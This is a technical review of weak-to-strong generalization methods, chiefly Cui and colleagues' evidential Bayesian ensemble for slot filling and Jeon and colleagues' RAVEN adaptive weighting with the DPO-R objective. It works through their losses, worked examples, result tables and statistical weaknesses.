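For the text-generation experiment, Cui and colleagues used the written transcriptions from SLURP, a dataset of about 16,500 commands to a home assistant. In their prompt, they list 55 slot types, such as date, person and music genre, and ask the model to return the slots it finds, with their values, as JSON (a text format of named fields). For the command "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", their sample answer has one field, "time", with the value "3 and 45 pm".

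The five weak models were GPT2-Large, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama, all with roughly a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 2,000 correctly labelled commands, they labelled another 2,000 for the student, Llama-2-7B. The metric was SLU-F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly extracted slots and gives partial credit when a value matches only some of the words or characters. The best weak model, Pythia, scored 0.680. The strong ceiling, Llama-2-7B trained on correct labels, scored 0.748.

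Slot filling is technically text generation, because the student writes its answer one token at a time. But the format is fixed and the values come from the command, so there is normally one right answer, and the task is structured extraction, far from open-ended writing. Having one right answer also weakens the analogy with differing human opinions, because when two weak models disagree about the time of a meeting, at least one is usually wrong.

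The weak models used 2,000 correct labels, and the ceiling model used another 2,000 from the same training set. Llama-2-7B should therefore have scored about 0.748 if it had been trained directly on the first 2,000. That is higher than the score of any weakly trained student, so the ensemble saves no labels here.

### Averaging losses or choosing one answer

The naive ensemble gives the student every weak model's label and takes a weighted sum of the losses:

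$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the student's prediction, *y*^(i) is the label from weak model *i*, and *w_i* is a weight fixed in advance. CE is cross-entropy, which for a hard label is the negative log of the probability the student assigns to that label. In slot filling, each weak model generates its own answer and the student trains on all five answers.

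Training the student on the outputs of several weak models works rather like a vote. Suppose three models give the time as "3 and 45 pm" and two give it as "45 pm". With equal weights, the loss at the point where the answers diverge is lowest when the student gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and "45" a probability of 0.4. A student that always writes the most probable token then follows the majority.

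Joint decoding instead selects one answer for the student to imitate. Each weak model proposes its *M* best answers using beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step. With five models and *M* = 5, this gives up to 25 candidates. Every weak model then scores every candidate by the probability it would assign to that text, and the candidate with the highest weighted total becomes the target:

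$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, P\big(y(m) \mid x, \theta_i\big)$$

where θ_i stands for the parameters of weak model *i* and λ_i for its weight. Cui and colleagues argue that this reduces the risk of training on a bad answer, since the models have to settle on one together.

The formula adds probabilities, but the accompanying text mentions "(log-)probabilities", and the choice can change which answer is selected. Suppose two models give answer A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and both give answer B a probability of 0.1. With equal weights, A has the higher sum of probabilities (0.501 against 0.2), but B has the higher sum of logarithms (−4.6 against −7.6). A very low probability from one model greatly reduces the sum of logarithms, so adding logarithms favours answers that every model rates as plausible over answers that only one model rates highly.

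### What the evidential loss measures

The Bayesian ensemble keeps all the weak labels, as the naive one does, but uses a loss from evidential deep learning (EDL). An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class, whereas an EDL classifier outputs the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The sum of these parameters, α₀, measures the total evidence, and the mean probability of class *k* is α_k/α₀. A larger α₀ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean.

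To compute the loss for a label of class *k*, Cui and colleagues average over all the probabilities π that the Dirichlet allows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\log \int \pi_k \,\text{Dir}(\pi \mid \alpha)\, d\pi = -\log \mathbb{E}[\pi_k] = -\log \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

The result is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the Dirichlet mean. Multiplying every α by the same number does not change its value, so this term cannot train the student to estimate the amount of evidence.

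For a yes-or-no question, the outputs α = (9, 1) and α = (1.8, 0.2) both give the first class a mean probability of 0.9. The first output has a total evidence of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.09 for that probability, while the second has a total evidence of only 2 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Yet both have a loss of 0.105 if the label is the first class and 2.303 if it is the second.

The amount of evidence affects training only through a second term, the regularizer:

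$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REG}} = \text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\pi \mid \tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\pi \mid \mathbf{1})\big), \qquad \tilde\alpha = y + (1-y)\odot\alpha$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula for α̃ sets the labelled class's parameter to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so only evidence for the other classes remains. The loss pulls the resulting Dirichlet distribution towards a uniform one. According to *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a correctly classified example with no evidence for other classes incurs no penalty.

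| Student's α | Label | Likelihood term | Regularizer |
|--|--|--|--|
| (9, 1) | First class | 0.105 | 0 |
| (1.8, 0.2) | First class | 0.105 | 2.39 |
| (9, 1) | Second class | 2.303 | 1.31 |
| (1.8, 0.2) | Second class | 2.303 | 0.14 |

When the label contradicts the student, the confident output receives about nine times the penalty of the tentative one, as intended. The 2.39 in the second row is an artefact of the example, because 0.2 is below 1 and the regularizer penalizes departures from 1 in both directions. In the standard version of EDL set out in *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, every α is at least 1, so a network could output (9, 1) but not (1.8, 0.2).

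Because of that lower limit, the penalty for expressing any given probability in a two-class problem is lowest when the less likely class is held at exactly 1. For example, going from (9, 1) to (18, 2) keeps the mean at 0.9 but raises the penalty, from 0 to 0.19 if the label is the first class and from 1.31 to 1.95 if it is the second. When the less likely class is at 1, the mean determines the total evidence, so the total carries no information of its own. A trained network will not reach this solution exactly, but the loss pushes it in that direction.

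### Disagreement between the weak models

Cui and colleagues wanted the Dirichlet to represent the range of opinion from which the weak labels come. Their combined loss for classification is a weighted sum over the weak models and over the classes, where *p_k*^(i) is the probability that weak model *i* gives to class *k*. It can be rearranged:

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_k p_k^{(i)}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{EDL}}(\alpha, k) = \sum_k \bar p_k\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{EDL}}(\alpha, k), \qquad \bar p_k = \sum_i w_i\, p_k^{(i)}$$

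The weak models affect the loss only through their weighted average. If three equally weighted models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 to the first class, the average is 0.6, and the student's loss is the same as if all three had assigned 0.6. The loss therefore does not distinguish disagreement among the models from uncertainty shared by all of them.

A loss that scored several labels together could distinguish the two distributions. Under (9, 1), two labels drawn from the same π are both the first class with probability 9/10 × 10/11, or 0.82, and are the first class followed by the second with probability 0.08. Under (1.8, 0.2), the same probabilities are 0.84 and 0.06. Agreement between labels would therefore favour the broader distribution and disagreement the narrower one, but a loss that scores each label separately discards this information.

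The naive loss also depends on the weighted average of the labels, because cross-entropy is linear in its target. Given the same weights and soft labels, the likelihood part of the Bayesian loss equals the naive loss. The two losses differ in the regularizer and in how the network produces its probabilities.

Despite the word "Bayesian", the method does not work out which weak models to trust, because the weights *w_i* are constants chosen beforehand. A standard Bayesian formulation would fit the Dirichlet's parameters by maximizing a marginal likelihood, whereas an EDL network predicts them directly from each input (*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, 2025). The resulting uncertainty estimates are also in doubt. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which itself uses EDL, recounts proofs that distributions concentrated on a single point minimize evidential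 losses. Minimizing such a loss should therefore not be expected to give the predicted distribution the right shape, and the paper treats EDL as a useful heuristic.

Applying the loss to text adds another complication because every token in the vocabulary becomes a class, and Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens. If each α had to be at least 1, a token would need an α of about 288,000 to have a mean probability of 0.9. Cui and colleagues found that the regularizer became very large here, so they scaled it to match the likelihood term and clamped extreme values. The slot-filling score depends only on the text the student writes, so it does not test whether the student's evidence values are meaningful.

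### Soft labels across different tokenizers

In slot filling, both the naive and the Bayesian ensemble benefit from soft labels, which Cui and colleagues pass to the student through the whole-word probabilities described earlier. Their example is the word "hello", which both tokenizers break into two pieces, possibly at different places. If the weak model's pieces are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the student's are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability of the word should be the same either way:

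$$P(\text{hello}) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)$$

The formula in an earlier version of the paper did not satisfy this condition because it split the word's probability into shares whose sum, rather than product, equals that probability. If the probability is 0.72, two equal shares are 0.36 each, and their product is only about 0.13.

Splitting the word's probability gives a value for the target token at each step, but a soft label also needs probabilities for all the other tokens. The method takes these from the student's prediction and rescales them. Suppose the student gives the target token 0.5 and two alternatives 0.3 and 0.2, and the weak model's confidence is 0.8. The soft label is then 0.8 for the target, 0.12 for the first alternative and 0.08 for the second. The student learns to raise the target token to 0.8 without changing the ratio between the alternatives.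 If the student had given the target 0.95, the label would lower it to 0.8.

The weak model therefore supplies only a choice of word and a single confidence score, and the rest of the label comes from the student. This should limit the damage from a wrong choice, provided the weak model is less confident when it is wrong.

### Results on slot filling

The Bayesian student averaged an SLU-F1 of 0.721 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.013. The naive ensemble without an auxiliary loss scored 0.716. The auxiliary loss is an optional term that Cui and colleagues adapted from Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. It trains the student towards its own most probable answer, with a weight that grows during training.

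The difference of 0.005 between the two ensembles is smaller than the standard error of the Bayesian average alone, which is about 0.0075. The reported values of performance gap recovered (PGR), 0.668 and 0.606, make the difference look larger because the gap between the weak models and the ceiling is narrow. Cui and colleagues calculate an ensemble's PGR against each weak model and report the average. Against Pythia, the best weak model, the values fall to about 0.60 and 0.53. Both students still beat Pythia by a good margin, and the Bayesian student's lead of 0.041 is more than five times the standard error.

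The results for joint decoding depended heavily on which weak models took part:

| Method | Weak models | SLU-F1 | PGR |
|--|--|--|--|
| Bayesian ensemble | All five | 0.721 ± 0.013 | 0.668 ± 0.166 |
| Joint decoding | GPT2-Large, OPT, Pythia | 0.703 ± 0.003 | 0.434 ± 0.032 |
| Joint decoding | The same three and BLOOM | 0.711 ± 0.008 | 0.549 ± 0.100 |
| Joint decoding | All five, TinyLlama not scoring | 0.706 ± 0.009 | 0.452 ± 0.086 |
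| Joint decoding | All five | 0.671 ± 0.010 | 0.037 ± 0.120 |

With all five models, joint decoding produced a student worse than Pythia. TinyLlama did little harm when it only proposed candidate answers, but a lot when it also helped choose among them. Increasing the number of candidates per model from five to ten lowered the five-model score further, to 0.650, but made no difference with the original three models. Cui and colleagues conclude that TinyLlama is poor at picking good answers. If the method adds log-probabilities, even a model with a small weight can decide the outcome, because one very low value outweighs modest differences among the others.

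The paper presents the Bayesian ensemble as more robust to a single poor model. The comparison supports this, but the naive ensemble also included TinyLlama and still scored 0.716. The robustness may come simply from keeping five separate targets, so a bad answer from one model affects only its own share of the loss. When joint decoding used the best set of four models, it trailed the Bayesian ensemble by 0.010, about one standard error of the difference.

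The earlier version of the paper, which used three weak models and a ceiling of 0.781, is helpful for comparing ensembles with single teachers. These are its SLU-F1 scores:

| Teacher | Hard labels | Soft labels | Soft labels and auxiliary loss |
|--|--|--|--|
| GPT2-Large alone | 0.673 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| OPT-1.3B alone | 0.634 | 0.593 | 0.703 |
| Pythia-1.4B alone | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.703 |
| Naive ensemble | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.700 |
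| Joint decoding | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Bayesian ensemble | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.726 |

The best score with a single teacher was 0.703. The naive ensemble's best score was 0.008 higher, and the Bayesian ensemble's was 0.023 higher. The ensembles that average losses also use three target answers per command instead of the one a single teacher provides, so each training step involves more text. Training a student on three different answers from Pythia would have shown how much the extra text matters.

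The scores have no error margins, and some look unstable. OPT's student scored 0.634 with hard labels, 0.593 with soft labels, and 0.703 with the auxiliary loss. The text of that version says that soft labels helped every single-teacher student, but the OPT result without the auxiliary loss contradicts this. A gap of about 0.02 between an ensemble and the best single teacher is therefore weak evidence.

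The Bayesian student scored 0.726 in the earlier version of the paper and 0.721 in the published one. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) still rose from 0.509 to 0.668, mainly because the ceiling fell from 0.781 to 0.748.

The evidence for the full Bayesian method is somewhat better on classification. With three weak models and a Qwen-7B student, it reached 85.5 percent on science exam questions in the earlier version, compared with 84.4 for the naive ensemble and 83.2 for the best single teacher. On CosmosQA, a commonsense reading comprehension test, it averaged 76.0 percent over three seeds (standard deviation 0.5), while the best single teacher's student averaged 73.1 (0.2). Without the auxiliary loss, the Bayesian ensemble scored 69.4 on CosmosQA and the naive ensemble scored 69.1.

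### What the Bayesian part adds

Without the auxiliary loss, the Bayesian ensemble led the naive one by 0.4 points on the science questions, 0.3 on CosmosQA and 0.4 on slot filling in the earlier version. Such small differences are to be expected, since the two methods have the same likelihood term. With the auxiliary loss, the Bayesian ensemble's lead grew to 1.1 points on the science questions and 2.6 on slot filling, where the loss improved the Bayesian student but made the naive one worse.

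The regularizer might explain this, because it penalizes strong evidence against a label and so could keep the student from becoming confident too early. The student's own predictions would then be better training targets when the auxiliary loss takes effect. But the auxiliary loss in the Bayesian method is also an EDL loss, and its own regularizer penalizes evidence for every answer except the one the student considers most likely. This could strengthen self-training directly. The ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a method) leave the regularizer in place, so they do not distinguish between these explanations. A run with the same outputs and auxiliary loss but without the regularizer would be a simple test.

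The ablations do show that soft labels matter a great deal. All three rows use the Bayesian loss on slot filling:

| Labels | SLU-F1 | PGR |
|--|--|--|
| One-hot (probability 1 for each target token) | 0.656 ± 0.016 | −0.145 ± 0.204 |
| Weak confidence for the target token only | 0.704 ± 0.025 | 0.453 ± 0.305 |
| Weak confidence, with the student's prediction for other tokens | 0.721 ± 0.013 | 0.668 ± 0.166 |

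With one-hot labels, the student scored below the best weak model, and the average PGR was negative. Adding the weak models' confidence in the target tokens raised the score by 0.048, almost ten times the published difference between the Bayesian and naive ensembles. Filling in the rest of each label from the student's prediction added another 0.017, but the variation between seeds is too large to be sure that this second gain is real.

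In the earlier version, the Bayesian ensemble scored 0.700 with one-hot labels, well above its best weak model, so one-hot labels don't always fail this badly. The later ensemble included TinyLlama. If TinyLlama's answers were often wrong, one-hot labels would have trained the student to learn them with full confidence, and soft labels would have reduced the damage. This would also explain why TinyLlama hurt joint decoding so much.

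### Where the model weights come from

The published Bayesian result used weights of 0.3 each for OPT and BLOOM, 0.2 for Pythia, and 0.1 each for GPT2-Large and TinyLlama. Cui and colleagues state that they based these on the weak models' performance. They compared these weights with equal weights and with dynamic weights, which change from one command to the next according to each model's confidence in its answer.

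| Weights | SLU-F1 | PGR |
|--|--|--|
| Fixed, based on measured performance | 0.721 ± 0.013 | 0.668 ± 0.166 |
| Equal | 0.715 ± 0.019 | 0.589 ± 0.237 |
| Dynamic, based on confidence | 0.687 ± 0.013 | 0.241 ± 0.163 |

The fixed weights gained 0.006 over equal ones, but the standard error was about 0.013, so this is not evidence of a real benefit, although the PGR values suggest one. The Bayesian ensemble with equal weights scored about the same as the naive ensemble with fixed weights. Dynamic weights were clearly worse, with a loss of 0.034. Cui and colleagues suggest that the soft labels already convey each model's confidence at every token, so applying it again to the whole answer is redundant. That explains the lack of a gain but not the loss. Perhaps some weak models are confident whether or not they are right, and dynamic weights give them too much influence.

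Someone supervising a system more capable than any human could not measure performance on the tasks that matter, because nobody would have the answers, but they could test the supervisors on easier questions with known answers. In this experiment, that would mean holding back some of the seed labels and scoring each weak model on them. The weights could legitimately be based on these scores as long as the easier questions resembled the harder ones.

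The weights follow the PGR of the student that each weak model trained on its own, not the weak models' own scores. Pythia was the best weak model at 0.680, yet it got a smaller weight than OPT, which scored 0.665. Calculating PGR requires training a student for every weak model, scoring it against correct answers, and knowing the strong ceiling. None of this would be possible in the situation the experiment is meant to simulate. If the PGR values came from the test set, the weights would also have given the ensemble an unfair advantage over methods that did not use the test set.

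PGR is a strange basis for choosing weights because it rewards a teacher for being worse than its student. In the earlier version, the students of OPT and Pythia both scored 0.703 with soft labels and the auxiliary loss, but OPT's student had a PGR of 0.322 and Pythia's only 0.233 because OPT itself had scored lower.

Correct answers also influenced the training settings. Cui and colleagues tuned the ceiling model's settings on a validation set and reused them for weak-to-strong training, on the grounds that weak-to-strong training should have no access to ground truth. This is a milder use of correct answers than choosing weights by measured performance, and it applied to every method.

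Equal weights avoid most of these problems and reduce performance very little on slot filling. Other methods estimate reliability from the labels themselves. FlyingSquid, an older technique for combining noisy labellers, infers their accuracy from how often they agree, which works best when their errors are independent. On CosmosQA without the auxiliary loss, it scored 69.9 percent, level with the Bayesian ensemble. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* describes a method that learns the weights during training without ground truth. The paper also re-implemented the Bayesian ensemble, which had mixed results against equal weighting on preference data.

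### Ranking the student's own answers

After supervised training, Cui and colleagues use the same weak models to build preference pairs from the student's own answers, for a further stage of conservative DPO. The scores are weighted likelihoods, as in joint decoding:

$$y_c = \arg\max_m \sum_i \lambda_i P\big(y_s(m) \mid x, \theta_i\big), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_m \sum_i \lambda_i P\big(y_s(m) \mid x, \theta_i\big)$$

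Here *y_s*(*m*) is the student's *m*th answer, *y_c* is the chosen response and *y_r* is the rejected one. The rule does not divide by length, although the paper's loss for the naive ensemble on text does.

The rule rewards answers to which the weak models assign high probability. This makes sense for slot filling, because the weak models learned from correct annotations and each command has essentially one right answer, so the most probable complete answer is their best estimate of the annotation.

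Without length normalization, though, an incomplete answer can beat a complete one. Suppose a command contains two slots. A complete answer of 24 tokens, with an average probability of 0.97 per token, has a total probability of 0.48. An answer that omits one slot and has 12 tokens at 0.95 each has a total of 0.54, so it would win. A well-trained weak model should prevent this by giving a low probability to ending the answer before the second slot. A weak model that often misses slots would not, and the preference pair would then train the student to miss them too.

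Open-ended writing lacks this safeguard. If a prompt has thousands of good answers, the weak model divides its probability among them, so each one is improbable however good it is. A short stock reply that suits many prompts can easily be more probable than any one detailed answer. Dividing by length would reduce the advantage of short replies, but the rule would still favour conventional wording over a better answer that the weak models would not have produced.

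## Learning the ensemble weights when the data shift

Cui and colleagues based their weights on how well each weak model performed, which a real supervisor may have no way to measure. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues propose RAVEN (robust adaptive weighting), which learns the weights while the student trains, without using correct answers. They designed it for cases where the weak models label data unlike their training data.

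RAVEN had the highest win rate in all three of its preference experiments. However, its lead over the next best method was only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points, and Jeon and colleagues report no repeated runs for these experiments. They also changed the training loss along with the weights, so it isn't clear that learning the weights was what helped.

### Weak models on unfamiliar data

A radiologist who is used to one type of scanner may misread images from another. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model (or person) learned from and the data it now has to judge. Jeon and colleagues measure it by the increase in a weak model's average loss:

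$$\Delta R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{student data}}[\mathcal{L}(f)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{weak training data}}[\mathcal{L}(f)]$$

If a weak model has an average loss of 0.50 on pairs like its training data and 0.75 on the pairs it labels for the student, the shift is 0.25. This measure does not distinguish unfamiliar data from harder data, since both raise the loss.

Models that are equally good on familiar data can behave quite differently on unfamiliar data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On familiar data, their accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point or less. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both summaries and helpfulness dialogues. If some weak models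 perform better than others when the data shift, giving them more weight could improve the ensemble.

### Adaptive weights and the warm-up

In classification, RAVEN combines the weak models' predictions into one soft label and trains the student on it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\Big(f_s(x),\, \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i f_i(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i = 1$$

Here *f_s* is the student, *f_i* is weak model *i*, and θ_i is that model's weight. The weak models stay fixed. For each batch of data, RAVEN takes one gradient step on the student's parameters and one on the weights. It then raises any weight below one millionth to one millionth and divides all the weights by their sum.

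With the student held fixed, this loss equals Σ θ_i C_i, where C_i is the cross-entropy between weak model *i*'s labels and the student's predictions. Training therefore shifts weight towards the weak model whose labels are closest to the student's predictions. Suppose three models start with equal weights and have cross-entropies of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, which is much larger than the real settings, one step changes the weights to 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28.

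This step does not measure accuracy. At the start of training, the student's predictions are poor, and one weak model may be closest to them by chance. That model gains weight, the student trains more on its labels and becomes more like it, and the model gains still more weight. Jeon and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the loss falls without the student learning much about the task. Dividing the weights by their sum adds to the problem. If all three cross-entropies were equal, the step would subtract the same amount from each weight, and the division would then increase the largest weight's share.

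To prevent the shortcut, RAVEN begins with a warm-up that keeps the weights equal and trains the student only on examples where all the weak models give the same answer. After the warm-up, the student trains on all the data and the weights can change. In the preference experiments, Jeon and colleagues tried warm-ups lasting 20 and 50 percent of training.

Unanimous labels are more accurate if the weak models are usually right and make different mistakes. Three models that are each right 65 percent of the time, with independent errors, all give the right answer on 27.5 percent of yes-or-no questions and all give the wrong one on 4.3 percent, so about 86 percent of their unanimous labels are correct. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would be 65 percent. If a shift reduced their accuracy to 40 percent, with errors still independent, only 23 percent of the unanimous labels would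 be correct, and the student would learn mostly mistakes during the warm-up.

Jeon and colleagues also argue mathematically that the best weak model should end up with the largest weight. They assume that the ensemble's average prediction resembles the best model's prediction. A student trained with equal weights then resembles the best model too, and the weights shift towards that model. The argument depends mostly on this assumption. If two of the three models share a mistake that the best model doesn't make, the average moves towards the mistake, and the best model loses weight because its prediction differs from the average.

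### The DPO-R objective

Preference training needs a different objective. In ordinary DPO, the weak models are used only to choose the preferred response. Their ensemble weights do not appear in the loss, so gradient descent cannot adjust them. Jeon and colleagues therefore introduce DPO-R, which includes the weak models' confidence in the loss.

Each weak model is now a reward model. DPO-R adds up the scores using the adaptive weights and converts the difference between the two responses into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula:

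$$r_{\text{ens}}(x,y) = \sum_i \theta_i r_i(x,y), \qquad q = \sigma\big(r_{\text{ens}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{ens}}(x,y_l)\big)$$

This probability replaces the constant β from DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-R}} = -\log\sigma\big(q\,a - (1-q)\,b\big)$$

where *a* is the log ratio of the student's probability to the reference model's for the chosen response, and *b* is the same for the rejected response. As an example, suppose three weak models score responses A and B:

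| Weak model | Reward for A | Reward for B | Difference |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The warm-up skips this pair because model 3 prefers B. Afterwards, the weights determine both the label and the two coefficients:

| Weights on models 1, 2 and 3 | Combined difference | Chosen response | Coefficient on chosen | Coefficient on rejected |
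|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.40 | A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.95 | A | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.15 | B | 0.54 | 0.46 |

When the ensemble favors neither response, both coefficients are 0.5, and DPO-R is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.5. As *q* approaches 1, the rejected response drops out of the loss and the student learns to make the chosen one more likely, much as in SFT. Because the two coefficients always add up to 1, the ensemble's confidence changes the balance between the two responses, but at the start of training an uncertain pair counts as much as a certain one.

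The way DPO-R updates the weights is less intuitive. Differentiating the loss with respect to one weight gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-R}}}{\partial \theta_i} = -\sigma(-u)\,q(1-q)\,(a+b)\,d_i, \qquad u = q\,a-(1-q)\,b$$

where *d_i* is weak model *i*'s reward difference, chosen minus rejected. The direction of the update depends on *a* + *b*, which shows whether the two responses have become more or less likely overall. Whether the student ranks them the way the weak model does would depend on *a* − *b* instead.

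If the weights are equal, A is chosen from the pair above. When *a* = 3 and *b* = −2, the student favours A by 5, the sum is 1, and the update moves weight towards model 1. When *a* = 2 and *b* = −3, the student still favours A by 5, but the sum is −1, so the update moves weight towards model 3, which prefers B. So if the code follows the published formula, the weights don't reliably move towards the weak models that agree with the student, whereas in classification they do. Jeon and colleagues don't discuss this, and image classification is the only task for which they show how the weights develop.

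Negative sums are common in ordinary DPO because both responses often become less likely as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the preferred response's probability. DPO-R pushes the rejected response's probability down less strongly, which may keep both probabilities higher, so the sum could be positive or negative in practice.

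### Results on dialogue preferences

The weak models were three copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with different random seeds, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. Jeon and colleagues tested three combinations of data:

- Helpfulness to harmlessness: the weak models learned from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and labelled pairs from the harmlessness part.
- Summarization to human-like dialogue: the weak models learned from comparisons of summaries and labelled the Human-Like DPO dataset. Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, describe how they made this dataset of 10,884 pairs. Llama 3 70B answered each question twice, once under a prompt asking for a conversational style (the chosen response) and once under a prompt asking for a formal, impersonal one (the rejected response).
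- Harmlessness only: both steps used harmlessness data, with no intended shift.

GPT-4o judged which of two responses was more harmless or more human-like, with the order randomized. These are the win rates in percent:

| Setting | Weak model | Single teacher | Uniform ensemble | Bayesian baseline | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Helpfulness to harmlessness | 59.82 | 61.38 | 62.73 | 61.41 | 64.04 | 66.98 |
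| Summarization to human-like | 57.50 | 67.86 | 68.09 | 68.18 | 70.37 | 83.00 |
| Harmlessness only | 59.82 | 61.49 | 61.43 | 62.83 | 63.60 | 66.98 |

Jeon and colleagues report that, across the two shifted settings, RAVEN increased performance gap recovered (PGR) by an average of 33 percent relative to the best alternative. Its win rate was 1.31 and 2.19 points higher than the best alternative's in those settings, and 0.77 points higher without a shift.

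The helpfulness-to-harmlessness test used 1,000 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two methods would be about 2.1 points if their results were independent, and is somewhat less in practice because both answered the same prompts. RAVEN's lead over the uniform ensemble is well below one standard error, and its 2.66-point lead over the single teacher is only a little above one. RAVEN's first place in all three settings is better evidence, because it would happen only once in 64 attempts if all four methods were equally good and the settings were independent.

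These figures account only for the choice of test prompts, and a new training seed could also change the win rates. Jeon and colleagues averaged ten runs for image classification and three for text classification, but for the preference experiments they report neither the number of runs nor the spread. The computation required may be the reason, since one DPO run took about five hours on eight H100 GPUs.

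Jeon and colleagues tuned the baselines and report that the search took about five days for each. They tried 24 combinations of settings for RAVEN (four learning rates for the student, three for the weights and two warm-up lengths) but only 12 for ordinary DPO (four learning rates and three values of β). Trying more settings gives a method more chances to do well by luck, but the advantage is probably small because they chose the settings by validation loss and not by win rate.

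Another problem is that the weak model's score and the ceiling are identical in the two harmlessness settings. Both should have changed at least slightly, because the weak models had different training data in each setting and the shifted setting gave the student three times as many pairs. Perhaps Jeon and colleagues measured them once and used them twice. The weak score's meaning is also unclear, since a reward model cannot write responses. These problems affect the PGR values but not the comparison between methods within a setting.

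It is also unclear what the trained models were compared against to calculate the win rates. Jeon and colleagues say they compared each trained model with the same model before DPO, but they also mention using preferred samples from HH-RLHF for the harmlessness settings. In those settings, GPT-4o judged only harmlessness, so a student could do well by refusing more requests, including safe ones.

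The shift seems to matter surprisingly little. The single teacher's student scored 61.38 percent with labels from a teacher trained on helpfulness and 61.49 percent with labels from one trained on harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who introduced the HH-RLHF data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that preference models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other. Labels worse than chance should have made the student more harmful.

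The extra training data may have hidden some of the damage, or the newer weak models may handle the change better. The win rate may also depend only weakly on the labels, as the first results on single annotators suggested. Jeon and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by reporting how often the weak models agreed with the human harmlessness labels and by training a student on random labels.

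### Learned weights or a different loss

Unlike the uniform ensemble, RAVEN learns the weights, uses a warm-up, and trains with DPO-R. Jeon and colleagues tested its components separately only on image classification, where the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, so we can't tell from the preference results which of these three differences was responsible.

The loss alone could plausibly explain part of the gain. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept DPO's usual coefficient on the chosen response and multiplied the rejected response's coefficient by a number between 0 and 1. It used the existing preference labels in UltraFeedback, without an ensemble. With Llama 3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the change improved on DPO in a win-rate comparison and could also improve results on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses.

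They explain the improvement by noting that the two responses in many pairs are similar, so making the rejected response less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. A smaller coefficient reduces this side effect but also shrinks the margin between the responses, so they recommend a multiplier fairly close to 1.

DPO-R has the same kind of asymmetry. In the three-model example, the coefficient on the rejected response is 0.67 times the coefficient on the chosen response when the weights are equal, and 0.39 times after the weights shift towards model 1. At 90 percent confidence, it would be 0.11 times. Running DPO-R with the weights fixed at one third each would show how much of RAVEN's lead comes from the loss. The explanation fits the harmlessness settings better than the human-like dialogues, where the two responses differ in style by design.

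### A partial re-test of the Bayesian ensemble

The table also shows how Cui and colleagues' approach performed when other researchers tested it. The Bayesian baseline did about as well as the uniform ensemble, which is a plain average. It was 1.32 points behind in the shift from helpfulness to harmlessness, 0.09 ahead on human-like dialogue and 1.40 ahead on harmlessness alone. Both methods averaged 64.1 percent across the three settings.

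However, the baseline reproduces only a small part of the original method. Jeon and colleagues trained three weak models with DPO, gave them equal weights and had them rank the two responses in each dataset pair by likelihood. The student then trained on these rankings with ordinary DPO. The baseline left out Cui and colleagues' varied model families, unequal weights and student-written responses, as well as their earlier training with evidential deep learning (EDL). The comparison therefore does not test whether EDL helps with preferences.

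The Bayesian baseline also ranked responses with DPO-trained models, whereas RAVEN used reward models, which were about ten points more accurate in Afzali and colleagues' tests. If the same gap held here, the baseline should have been at a disadvantage in all three settings, yet it came second in two of them. Either the student's win rate is not very sensitive to label accuracy, or differences of a point or so are mostly noise.

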